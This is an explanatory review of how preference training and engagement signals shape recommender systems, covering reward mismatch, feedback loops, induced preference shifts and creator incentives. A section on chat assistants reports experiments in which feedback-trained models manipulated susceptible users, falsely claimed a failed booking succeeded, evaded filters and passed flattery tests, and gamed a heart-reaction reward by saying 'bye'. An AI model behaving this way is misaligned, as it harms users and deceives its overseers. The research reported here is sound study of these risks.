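| Gain from preference stage alone | Spotify credits DPO with the 4%, but the control is unclear | Clicks about +0.9%, transactions about +1.3%, difference not tested | Not isolated; the earlier fixed mixture had no significant effect on engagement | Not isolated; daily updates helped by an amount shown only in a chart | Daily users +0.027 points, click-through +0.077 points |

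## When does engagement depart from what users value?

The A/B tests at Kuaishou, JD and Taobao mostly measured what users did, such as watching, clicking, ordering and coming back. A system trained on this behaviour will serve users well if they do these things because the recommendations are good for them. Otherwise, the system has a reward mismatch, a difference between the signal it is trained on and what is good for the user.

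Suppose a user watches video X for 60 seconds and later rates their satisfaction with it at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They watch video Y for 40 seconds and rate it 0.7. If an engineer labels pairs by watch time, X becomes the chosen video and Y the rejected one, and DPO raises X's probability relative to Y's. The log correctly records that the user watched X for longer, but they were more satisfied with Y. More data won't correct this mismatch. If the user watches many videos like X and Y in the same way, the added pairs will reinforce the ranking of X above Y.

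The engineer could add satisfaction to the reward:

$$r=\frac{\text{seconds}}{100}+w\times\text{satisfaction}$$

X then scores 0.6 + 0.3*w* and Y scores 0.4 + 0.7*w*, so Y wins only when *w* exceeds 0.5. At *w* = 0.4, the scores are 0.72 and 0.68, and the pair gets the same label as it would without the satisfaction data. The threshold also depends on the units. If the engineer divides the seconds by 60 instead of 100, Y wins only when *w* exceeds 0.83. A company's statement that its ranking includes satisfaction therefore means little without the weight and the scale.

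### A model of people who watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having two sets of preferences. One belongs to an impulsive self that reacts to the item on the screen, and the other to a considered self that thinks about the visit as a whole. The model treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. The platform in the model wants to make users happy, but it can only see how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and who may want more or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

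The user views items one at a time. Each item is worth *v* on average to the considered self and takes up time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

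On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* in lost time. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and its net value to the user, *S*, are

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the considered self never opens the app, and both are zero. The table shows invented cases with *W* = 1.

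| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.889 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish, and each item is better | 2.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 4.2 |
| More moreish still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these changes lengthen the visit from five items to nine, so an A/B test that counted items would show the same 80% gain for each. But the user's net value rises to 9 with one change and falls to 4.2 and 1 with the other two. The platform can't tell from visit length which change it has made.

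More engagement means more value when the content gets better or stays interesting for longer, and less value when only its moreishness increases. Quality and moreishness often change together, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. Net value then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 and falls after that. The visit keeps getting longer until it reaches about 13.6 items, where its net value to the user is zero. If *p* increases any further, the user quits altogether.

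Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest visits leave the user with a net value of zero, both when moreishness rises alone and when it rises with quality in a particular way. While a visit still has positive net value, increasing moreishness slightly makes it longer without driving the user away, so a platform that maximises visit length will keep increasing moreishness until that value reaches zero.

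The model also suggests that return visits are better evidence of value than time spent, because the considered self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user values visiting more than the alternative, not how much more. The users in the table with net values of 9 and 1 would both come back.

The model assumes that users can predict what a typical visit will be worth, and that their tastes and the mix of content stay fixed. It also defines value by users' considered preferences, although someone could reasonably object that impulsive enjoyment counts too. The model shows that a well-meaning platform can make its users worse off by maximising engagement, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

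### Do people value what they click on?

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested recommendations based on actual and ideal preferences. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

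In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. This was the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The table compares the results for the 2,504 participants whose two predicted articles differed. Apart from the percentages, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

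| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were more likely to choose the articles they later enjoyed more, so clicks were a fair guide to enjoyment, though not to whether people felt better off. In the example of videos X and Y, "satisfaction" could mean either enjoyment or feeling better off, so an engineer who measures it with a survey has to decide which to ask about.

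Each person in the experiment read only one article, and had to read it whether or not they had chosen it. People may also overstate how much they value articles they think they ought to read. The difference in willingness to use the service again is small and is based on stated intentions rather than actual return visits. Still, random assignment makes this good evidence that a system can get more clicks and provide more enjoyment with articles that people judge less worthwhile.

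*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a real feed, that of Twitter, now X. In February 2023, the study collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

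Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger and left readers angrier. By contrast, in Twitter's own earlier A/B tests, the algorithm led people to spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did.

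A small gain in preference together with more time spent is only weak evidence against engagement ranking. The political result is more worrying because it shows that an algorithm can do well on average but still do worse in one category than a feed of the latest posts.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility between political groups, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore conflict with other goals, such as exposing them to different views.

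The study is limited because it captured the feeds at only one point in time, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling.

### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with people's broader values. They recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024 and measured how important each person considered 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from their algorithmic "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You".

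The study compared these estimates with users' own values using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that X favours values in the same order as the user, and −1 the opposite order. Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with users' values, so people broadly followed accounts that shared them. For the values that the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.150 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication found a similar result for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037).

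These correlations are modest, and the amplification estimates seem to describe X's general pattern rather than each person's feed. The study is therefore better evidence of which values X amplifies overall than of how well X personalises for any one user.

To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined what participants liked, reposted and replied to during the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values in those posts matched the participants' own.

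| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the content they replied to fitted their values much less well. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the finding by claiming that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's data, that can't be true of likes and reposts, which make up most of the engagement.

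Replies were only 6.8% of these actions, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight at 27 times a like. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines X's published code, puts the reply weight at ten times the like weight, which would make the share about 42%. It also notes that without such weights, rare actions would have little effect on the ranking.

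Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a cycle in which users reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm predicts more replies to similar posts and shows more of them, and users reply again. Their direct evidence is thin. The data on participants' own actions cover 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. The study is also observational. The researchers did not randomly vary the reply weight to see how people's feeds changed, and they call for causal tests.

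X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post on 18 August 2026 that the finding "is no longer true" (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). He said that X had increased the effect of the reply predictor 15-fold for friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

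Bier gave no data in that post, so outsiders can't check the size of the reduction. The change is plausible, and a study of feeds from 2024 can't show how X ranks posts now. But Bier's response also supports Epstein and colleagues' explanation. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. For the period before the change, his statement as someone who ran the product is probably better evidence of the cycle than 65 replies.

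### The case for engagement

Engagement data is more plentiful than survey responses, likes or dislikes, because a log has some for every item shown. A system that learned only from considered judgements would have almost no data on most users and most items.

Engagement also often agrees with what people want. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommendations based on actual preferences beat random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. Likes and reposts on X matched people's values fairly well. The mismatch between engagement and values seems to depend heavily on the action and the kind of content.

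Companies also have a reason to avoid recommendations that users regret, because disappointed users may leave. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that low-quality content usually hurts retention, which is why platforms supplement engagement with measures of quality. But sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisan politics, often improves retention. Users often prefer it too, and experiments that asked them what they wanted to see have had mixed results, so stated preferences may not always favour calmer or more respectable content.

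Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended ranked feeds in September 2026, while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Constantin (2026), *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, quotes him as warning that a chronological feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. He said that without ranking, engagement falls by up to 50% and satisfaction scores also drop sharply.

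The only evidence in Constantin's account is the 50% figure, the statement about satisfaction and the explanation about brands. To judge the claim about satisfaction, we would need to know what the survey asked, how many people answered, and whether Instagram assigned them to the chronological feed at random, since people who choose to switch may differ from those who don't. The 50% figure is also an upper limit rather than an average.

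Constantin replies that the law's supporters want lower engagement, since they regard time on the platform as the harm. That is a fair answer to Mosseri's point about engagement, but not to his point about satisfaction. Much lower satisfaction with a chronological feed would count against it even for someone who thinks people spend too long on Instagram. Constantin also argues that brands post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If so, a chronological feed might improve once brands adjusted, and a short test would miss this.

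Satisfaction could fall on a chronological feed even if engagement ranking were far from ideal. Someone who follows 500 accounts has probably relied on the algorithm to filter their posts, and a chronological feed shows them everything. Milli and colleagues found only a slight overall preference for Twitter's ranked tweets over the latest ones, but they studied a different platform and asked about individual tweets, so their result doesn't refute Mosseri's. Feeds can also be ranked in other ways. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones.

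### What happens over weeks or months?

People may change their minds about an article they have just read, and they can get used to a feed or tire of it. Longer experiments are therefore more relevant to user welfare, but it is hard to judge engagement ranking from their results so far.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) published a randomised experiment on X in *Nature*. Nearly 5,000 US users spent seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effects.

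This is strong evidence that ranking can affect people outside the app, but a change in political opinion isn't a measure of well-being, and people may or may not endorse their new opinions on reflection. The asymmetry still matters for the dispute about Instagram, because it means turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects of turning it on.

Milli and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others, which found that the platforms' ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups. It measured hostility from two weeks to three months after the experiment began. In the Twitter study, people felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets, but such feelings may fade. However, an experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't detect an effect that works through what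 everyone posts. If ranking encourages people to write angrier posts, both groups will see them.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 and 2022 in which researchers induced people to stop using social media. These people did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier, which fits the model's prediction that people can spend a lot of time on something that does little for them. But quitting removes friends' messages, advertisements and notifications as well as the ranking, so the experiments can't show whether a different recommender would have made people better off.

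Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If they are right, training on engagement alone sometimes fails even by a company's own commercial standard. Their agreement is informative because they had seen internal experiments that outsiders can't see, but this also means outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

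### How much of this applies to DPO?

Nobody has shown that X or Instagram trains these feeds with DPO. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, and X's published code combines such predictions using fixed weights. The evidence from these feeds therefore can't show that DPO harms users or is worse than other methods.

The argument about labels also applies to DPO, because DPO learns whatever ordering its pairs contain. Suppose users watch X for longer than Y in 80% of comparisons, and the engineer labels the pairs by watch time. If training fully fits those labels, the policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of X against Y by 4 at β = 1, and by about a million at β = 0.1. Even if the labels are accurate, most of those users may think Y was the better use of their time. In that case, a policy trained with a low β would almost never show the video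 they value more, even though the difference in watch time was moderate.

A higher beta keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy, which helps only if the reference policy better reflects what users value. In most recommenders, the reference policy also learned from clicks and watch time, so it already has much of the same mismatch between engagement and what users value.

Changing the objective can also take longer with DPO. If a feed adds up separate predictions, its engineers can give replies less weight by changing a number, as X apparently did for strangers' posts relative to friends' posts. With DPO, they have to relabel the pairs and retrain the policy.

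The size of the mismatch on X doesn't carry over to other platforms. Angry replies to political posts have no close equivalent in JD's product feed, where the strongest signal is an order. Orders cost money and usually take some thought, so they probably reflect people's considered preferences better than watch time does, although people also regret purchases. Short-video apps seem more prone to the mismatch, because the next video can start before the user has decided to watch it.

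Explicit complaints, such as user 48213's "not interested" click on the street prank, reveal some of these cases. But if the user had watched the prank to the end, felt it was a waste of time and moved on without clicking anything, the log would contain the same record as for a video they were glad they watched.

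## How does training on its own logs change a recommender and its users?

User 48213 watched the street prank to the end. If the next version of the recommender learns from this and shows more pranks, next week's log will contain more pranks, and the version after that will train on them. This cycle is a feedback loop, and a small error in one round can grow in later rounds.

As a recommender repeatedly trains on its own logs, its data can narrow because it only gets reactions to what it shows. Users' tastes can also shift in response to what they see, and creators can start to make more of whatever the system promotes. Engineers can often repair narrow data by showing people more varied items, but they can't easily restore users' old tastes or obtain the items creators would otherwise have made.

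### How small differences compound

Suppose the policy gives videos A and B equal probability for a user, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the user would pick A over B 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.5, exact DPO multiplies A's odds against B by *e*^(0.1/0.5), or 1.22, which raises A's share of the two videos' combined probability from 50% to 55%.

If the engineer trains again with the original reference policy, the answer is 55% again. The result is different if each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, as in OneRec. The odds then grow by the same factor every time, so after *n* rounds they are

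$$\frac{\pi_n(A)}{\pi_n(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{n\,[r(A)-r(B)]}{\beta}\right)$$

| Rounds | A's share, fixed reference | A's share, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% |
| 10 | 55% | 88% |
| 20 | 55% | 98% |

Ten rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05. After ten rounds, the recommender shows B 12% of the time, even though the user would still choose it 47.5% of the time.

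This is fine if A really is better and the user doesn't mind repetition. But the calculation is the same if A's lead of 0.1 is an error in the reward model.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) reaches a related result for models retrained on outputs that users select. If the selection follows a reward model, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward, even without a preference optimisation algorithm. Maximising expected reward does not favour variety unless the reward function includes it.

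The table assumes that every round finds the exact optimum and that rewards never change. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the drift is slower. Rewards also change as people get bored. If A's advantage disappeared once it filled 70% of the feed, further training would not push its share much higher.

Mixing in real data can also stop the drift. Suppose the engineer fits each new reference to a mixture, half from the latest policy and half from the original data, in which A and B were equally common. A's share then levels off at about 60%. The 2024 paper also studies the stability of retraining with some real data in every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes experiments and proofs by others in which enough real data prevented models from collapsing. For a recommender, the closest equivalent to "real" data is behaviour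 that the recommender didn't cause, such as searches a user typed unprompted.

Exploration, in which the system fills some places at random, also helps. If it fills 10% of places at random from A and B, each video always gets at least 5% of the showings, so the engineer keeps receiving reactions to B and can find out if A's lead was an error. If the lead is real, the policy that fills the other 90% of places will still drift towards A.

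### When exposure affects the labels

The calculation so far assumed that the rewards reflect only what users like. In a log, exposure bias also affects how often each item is chosen, which makes the loop much stronger.

Suppose users like A and B equally, but by chance the current policy shows A 51% of the time, so A gets 51% of the clicks. With random rejected items, the formula from Gao and colleagues multiplies the reference odds by the click odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1 and a moving reference, each round therefore squares the odds of A against B. Over six rounds, A's share rises from 51% to 52%, 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93%, even though users like both items equally.

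A fixed reference doesn't necessarily prevent this. With β = 0.5 and a reference that always gives the two videos equal probability, the odds still square with each round of training, because the extra clicks are counted in the labels.

Drawing the rejected items in proportion to how often the system showed them would solve the problem in this example. A would be the chosen item slightly more often, but also the rejected item slightly more often, and the two effects would cancel.

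### SPRec trains against the model's own favourites

Gao and colleagues' SPRec uses a similar idea. In each round, the current model recommends an item for every training example. This recommendation becomes the rejected item, and the item the user actually picked remains the chosen one. The engineer runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with the latest model as the reference, and repeats the process five times.

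When the model recommends an item too often, that item also appears more often as a rejected item, so training lowers its probability more. In the exact formula with β = 1, one round would make the policy match item popularity in the log, and later rounds would not change it. Self-play can therefore remove concentration that training adds, but not the popularity bias already in the log.

Gao and colleagues tested SPRec with a small Llama model and about 1,000 test cases per dataset. The table shows the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items, so a lower figure means less concentration.

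| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | CDs | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (BIGRec) | 25.6% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| S-DPO, random rejected items | 24.5% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 35.1% |
| SPRec | 15.1% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 25.6% |

SPRec reduced concentration on all four datasets. It also recommended a wider range of items. On MovieLens, 28% of its recommendations were distinct, compared with 19% for supervised fine-tuning.

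The table gives less support to the claim that DPO inherently makes recommendations more concentrated, because S-DPO's recommendations were less concentrated than those of supervised fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. The evidence for amplification comes from the formula and the earlier test, neither of which fully reflects normal training. The formula describes an optimum that normal training stops before reaching, and the test left out the user histories that normal training uses.

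Gao and colleagues tested what the self-play pairs contributed by replacing them with random rejected items and keeping everything else the same. The top three items' share rose to 22.2% on MovieLens, 33.8% on Goodreads and 25.4% on CDs. On Steam it was 25.3%, slightly better than with self-play. So the choice of rejected items explains most of the improvement on the first three datasets and none of it on Steam.

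The effect on accuracy is mixed. On MovieLens, SPRec ranked the user's next film in its top five about four more times per 1,000 cases than supervised fine-tuning did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Goodreads, it scored 0.025 on NDCG@5, well below S-DPO's 0.031. Removing the supervised step cut the top three items' share on MovieLens to 8.4%, but more than halved accuracy.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* later partly supported SPRec's accuracy claims. SPRec beat S-DPO on all three datasets, with NDCG@10 scores of 0.060 against 0.058 for toys, 0.114 against 0.108 for industrial products and 0.0247 against 0.0233 for local businesses on Yelp. The result is credible because the team included S-DPO's developers. Their new method, ReRe, did better still by sampling rejected items from the policy during training instead of from a frozen copy.

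That comparison measured accuracy, not concentration. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) includes SPRec in a test of how much exposure popular items get. The paper reports a better overall balance for its own method, NPRec, but also reports that some specialised methods reduced bias more on individual measures.

In the ReRe experiments, the policy's output also narrowed within a single training run. The share of distinct items among repeated samples for the same user fell sharply as training went on. ReRe therefore uses beam search, which returns different items by design. This gave training more varied examples but didn't make the policy's own probabilities less concentrated.

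Every round of SPRec uses the same historical choices, and no user reacts to its recommendations. It therefore tests a feedback loop within training, whereas a deployed system's loop also includes users' reactions.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated that longer loop. They created about 4,900 simulated shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys, each based on a real Amazon customer's history. In every cycle, a recommender showed each shopper five products, and a language model playing the shopper picked one. The recommender then retrained on the picks. The shoppers also revised their profiles every five cycles, so their tastes could change.

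After 15 cycles, recommendations covered a narrower mix of product categories in nearly every combination of model and dataset. Yang and colleagues also measured how much different shoppers' recommendations overlapped, dividing the number of products two lists shared by the total number of distinct products across them. With lists of five, one shared product gives 0.11 and two give 0.25.

| Model | Office products, cycle 15 | Toys, cycle 15 |
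|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 |

They conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to this convergence. The office results fit that conclusion, but on toys OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four. Its overlap started at 0.048, peaked at 0.103 in the fourth cycle, and ended only slightly above where it started.

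Narrowing was also worse when the codes identifying items were derived from which items people buy together rather than from product descriptions, probably because codes based on purchases also reflect popularity. Larger models kept using a wider range of codes.

The version of OneRec in this test used open-source code and had only supervised training. The test therefore shows that narrowing can happen without DPO, but not whether DPO makes it worse. The simulated shoppers also had to choose a product from every list, so if they disliked all five, the least bad one still became a positive example. A real customer could have left without choosing.

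Variety can increase for each person while decreasing overall. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), retraining on simulated purchases broadened what individual customers bought but, with most of the recommenders, concentrated total demand on fewer items. If 100 customers each buy a different niche product, and a recommender persuades all of them to buy the same two bestsellers as well, each person's range triples, but the bestsellers now account for two-thirds of sales. A company that tracked only the variety in each customer's basket would miss this concentration.

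*EchoTrace* (2026) describes a simulation that can vary the share of new training data that comes from a language-model recommender, for example half instead of all. A partial share is closer to most real platforms, where people also search, follow links and get suggestions from friends.

### Can a system gain by changing its users?

A recommender can raise engagement by finding items that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes so that they are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training for long-term engagement rewards both. Some tastes lead to more engagement because there is more content for them, or because people who have them react more strongly or predictably. A system that collects rewards over many steps can therefore gain by moving users towards those tastes.

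A made-up example shows why the number of steps a recommender optimises over matters. A cookery video produces an engagement of 0.6 each time and leaves the user's tastes unchanged. A prank video produces 0.5 at first, but each viewing makes the user keener on pranks, so the next one produces 0.1 more. A system that maximises engagement one step ahead picks cookery every time and totals 6 over ten steps. A system that maximises the ten-step total picks pranks and reaches 9.5, accepting lower engagement at first because the pranks change the user's tastes.

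Ordinary DPO is a one-step method. It compares two outputs for the same user in the same situation, and its loss has no term for how a recommended video affects the user later. GRPO with a reward for each video is also a one-step method. The YouTube system optimised over more than one step, because it added up activity over several hours.

A one-step system can still change users, even though it has no incentive to. If the first prank earned 0.65 instead of 0.5, the system would choose it only because it earned more than cookery that day. The user's taste for pranks would grow just as it did under the ten-step system, and the next round of training would use data that reflected the stronger taste.

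A long-term incentive can also enter DPO through its labels. An engineer might label as "chosen" whichever of two lists led to more visits over the following month. DPO would then favour lists that brought people back, including any that did so by changing what people wanted. The same could happen if a company trained many one-step versions and always kept the one with the best long-term retention.

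Carroll and colleagues tested the argument on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. They scored each system by the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes the users would have developed with random recommendations.

| System | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
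| Multi-step | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Multi-step with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The multi-step system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. It shifted users' tastes into the same small region, where their choices were more predictable. The one-step system shifted tastes in the same direction, but by less.

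The penalised system rewarded items that also suited the users' initial tastes and their tastes under random recommendations, so its high scores on those two measures are unsurprising. However, avoiding the shift reduced engagement relatively little in this simulation. Preserving old tastes isn't always good for people. Someone may be glad to discover jazz through a recommender, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty would discourage some harmless changes.

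They built the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they warn that this won't hold everywhere. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful shifting occurs in practice. The simulation is good evidence that the incentive can exist, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is on Kuaishou or Spotify.

### Chat assistants trained on user feedback

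Two experiments with chat assistants are relevant because they trained on users' reactions, much as recommenders do. Neither involved a recommender or DPO.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a version of Llama with KTO, which learns from single liked or disliked outputs. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. At first the assistant behaved well in almost all situations, but within a few rounds it learned to exploit the feedback.

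When simulated users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and gave good feedback for encouragement, the assistant encouraged them. In another task, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The team then made only some of the users in the first task susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

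This is a serious concern for recommenders, which are designed to adapt to each user. Suppose a change makes 2% of users worse off by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 satisfaction scale and everyone else better off by 0.02. Average satisfaction rises by about 0.01, so the change would look like a success in an A/B test that reports only the average.

The harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of only one or two turns. Longer conversations, of up to ten turns, didn't make it significantly worse, although training on them was unstable. The model could get a better rating immediately from a person who was already susceptible, so it didn't need to change anyone's tastes over time. One-step training therefore still rewards exploiting users as they are, even though it removes the incentive to change them over time.

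Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice. They argue that some real people would react similarly, which is plausible. The experiment shows what training will do if such feedback exists, but it can't establish how many real people would give it.

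Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's experiment with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict when people would put a heart, called a Love reaction, on a reply from the Meta AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. This correlation may exist simply because satisfied people are more likely both to give hearts and to keep using the assistant.

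The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt. Training favoured the highest-scoring reply and penalised moving too far from the original model. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The table compares versions that gave different weights to predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (A/B test) | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
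| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users to the versions, and each user may have sent many prompts, so the true interval is probably wider and could include zero.

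Users often gave a heart when a pleasant conversation ended, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model exploited this signal by saying "bye" more often. The most heavily trained version began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes in every reply. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

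Before this training, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts, measured across ten earlier versions of the assistant. Han and colleagues had not trained those versions to get hearts. A score can predict users' behaviour well until a model is trained to raise it and learns to produce farewells instead of better answers.

A recommender's equivalent might be a video that saves its ending for the last second. Meta's test covers only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the goodbyes would have become more common with further rounds. Retraining on the new conversations might even have corrected the problem, if people had stopped giving hearts to unwanted goodbyes.

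### How creators respond

The discussion so far has assumed that the catalogue stays the same. On a real platform, people who post videos can see which ones do well and make more like them. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes ranking by engagement as a selection environment, in which the ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes.

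Suppose half of a platform's creators make recipes and half make pranks, and the feed favours pranks. If 10% of the remaining recipe makers switch to pranks every month, recipes will fall from 50% of new videos to 14% in a year. If an engineer then replaced the recommender with a random feed of new videos, users would still see 86% pranks, because the first recommender had changed what creators make.

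Clementson argues that this also explains why the risks can be serious despite the mixed results of experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. Even if a feed changes few minds in the short term, it could affect what is available for everyone to read.

The argument also applies to content other than misinformation, and the effect needn't be harmful. If a recommender rewarded clear, useful recipes, more people would publish them. Clementson's commentary includes no measurements, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but no estimate of its size. How fast creators adapt probably depends on how much they earn from views and how easily they can see what the system promotes.

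Preference training could speed up the change if it makes exposure more concentrated. In the ten-round example, the maker of video B loses most of their audience even though users like B almost as much as A. If they stop posting, adjusting beta later won't recover the videos they would have made.

### What has been measured on real platforms?

| Change | Simulations, theory and argument | Evidence from real platforms |
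|---|---|---|
| Data narrow | Yang and colleagues found narrowing over 15 cycles; Gao and colleagues tested a loop within training | Kuaishou found that learning from OneRec's own recommendations raised engagement, but it didn't track variety over many rounds |
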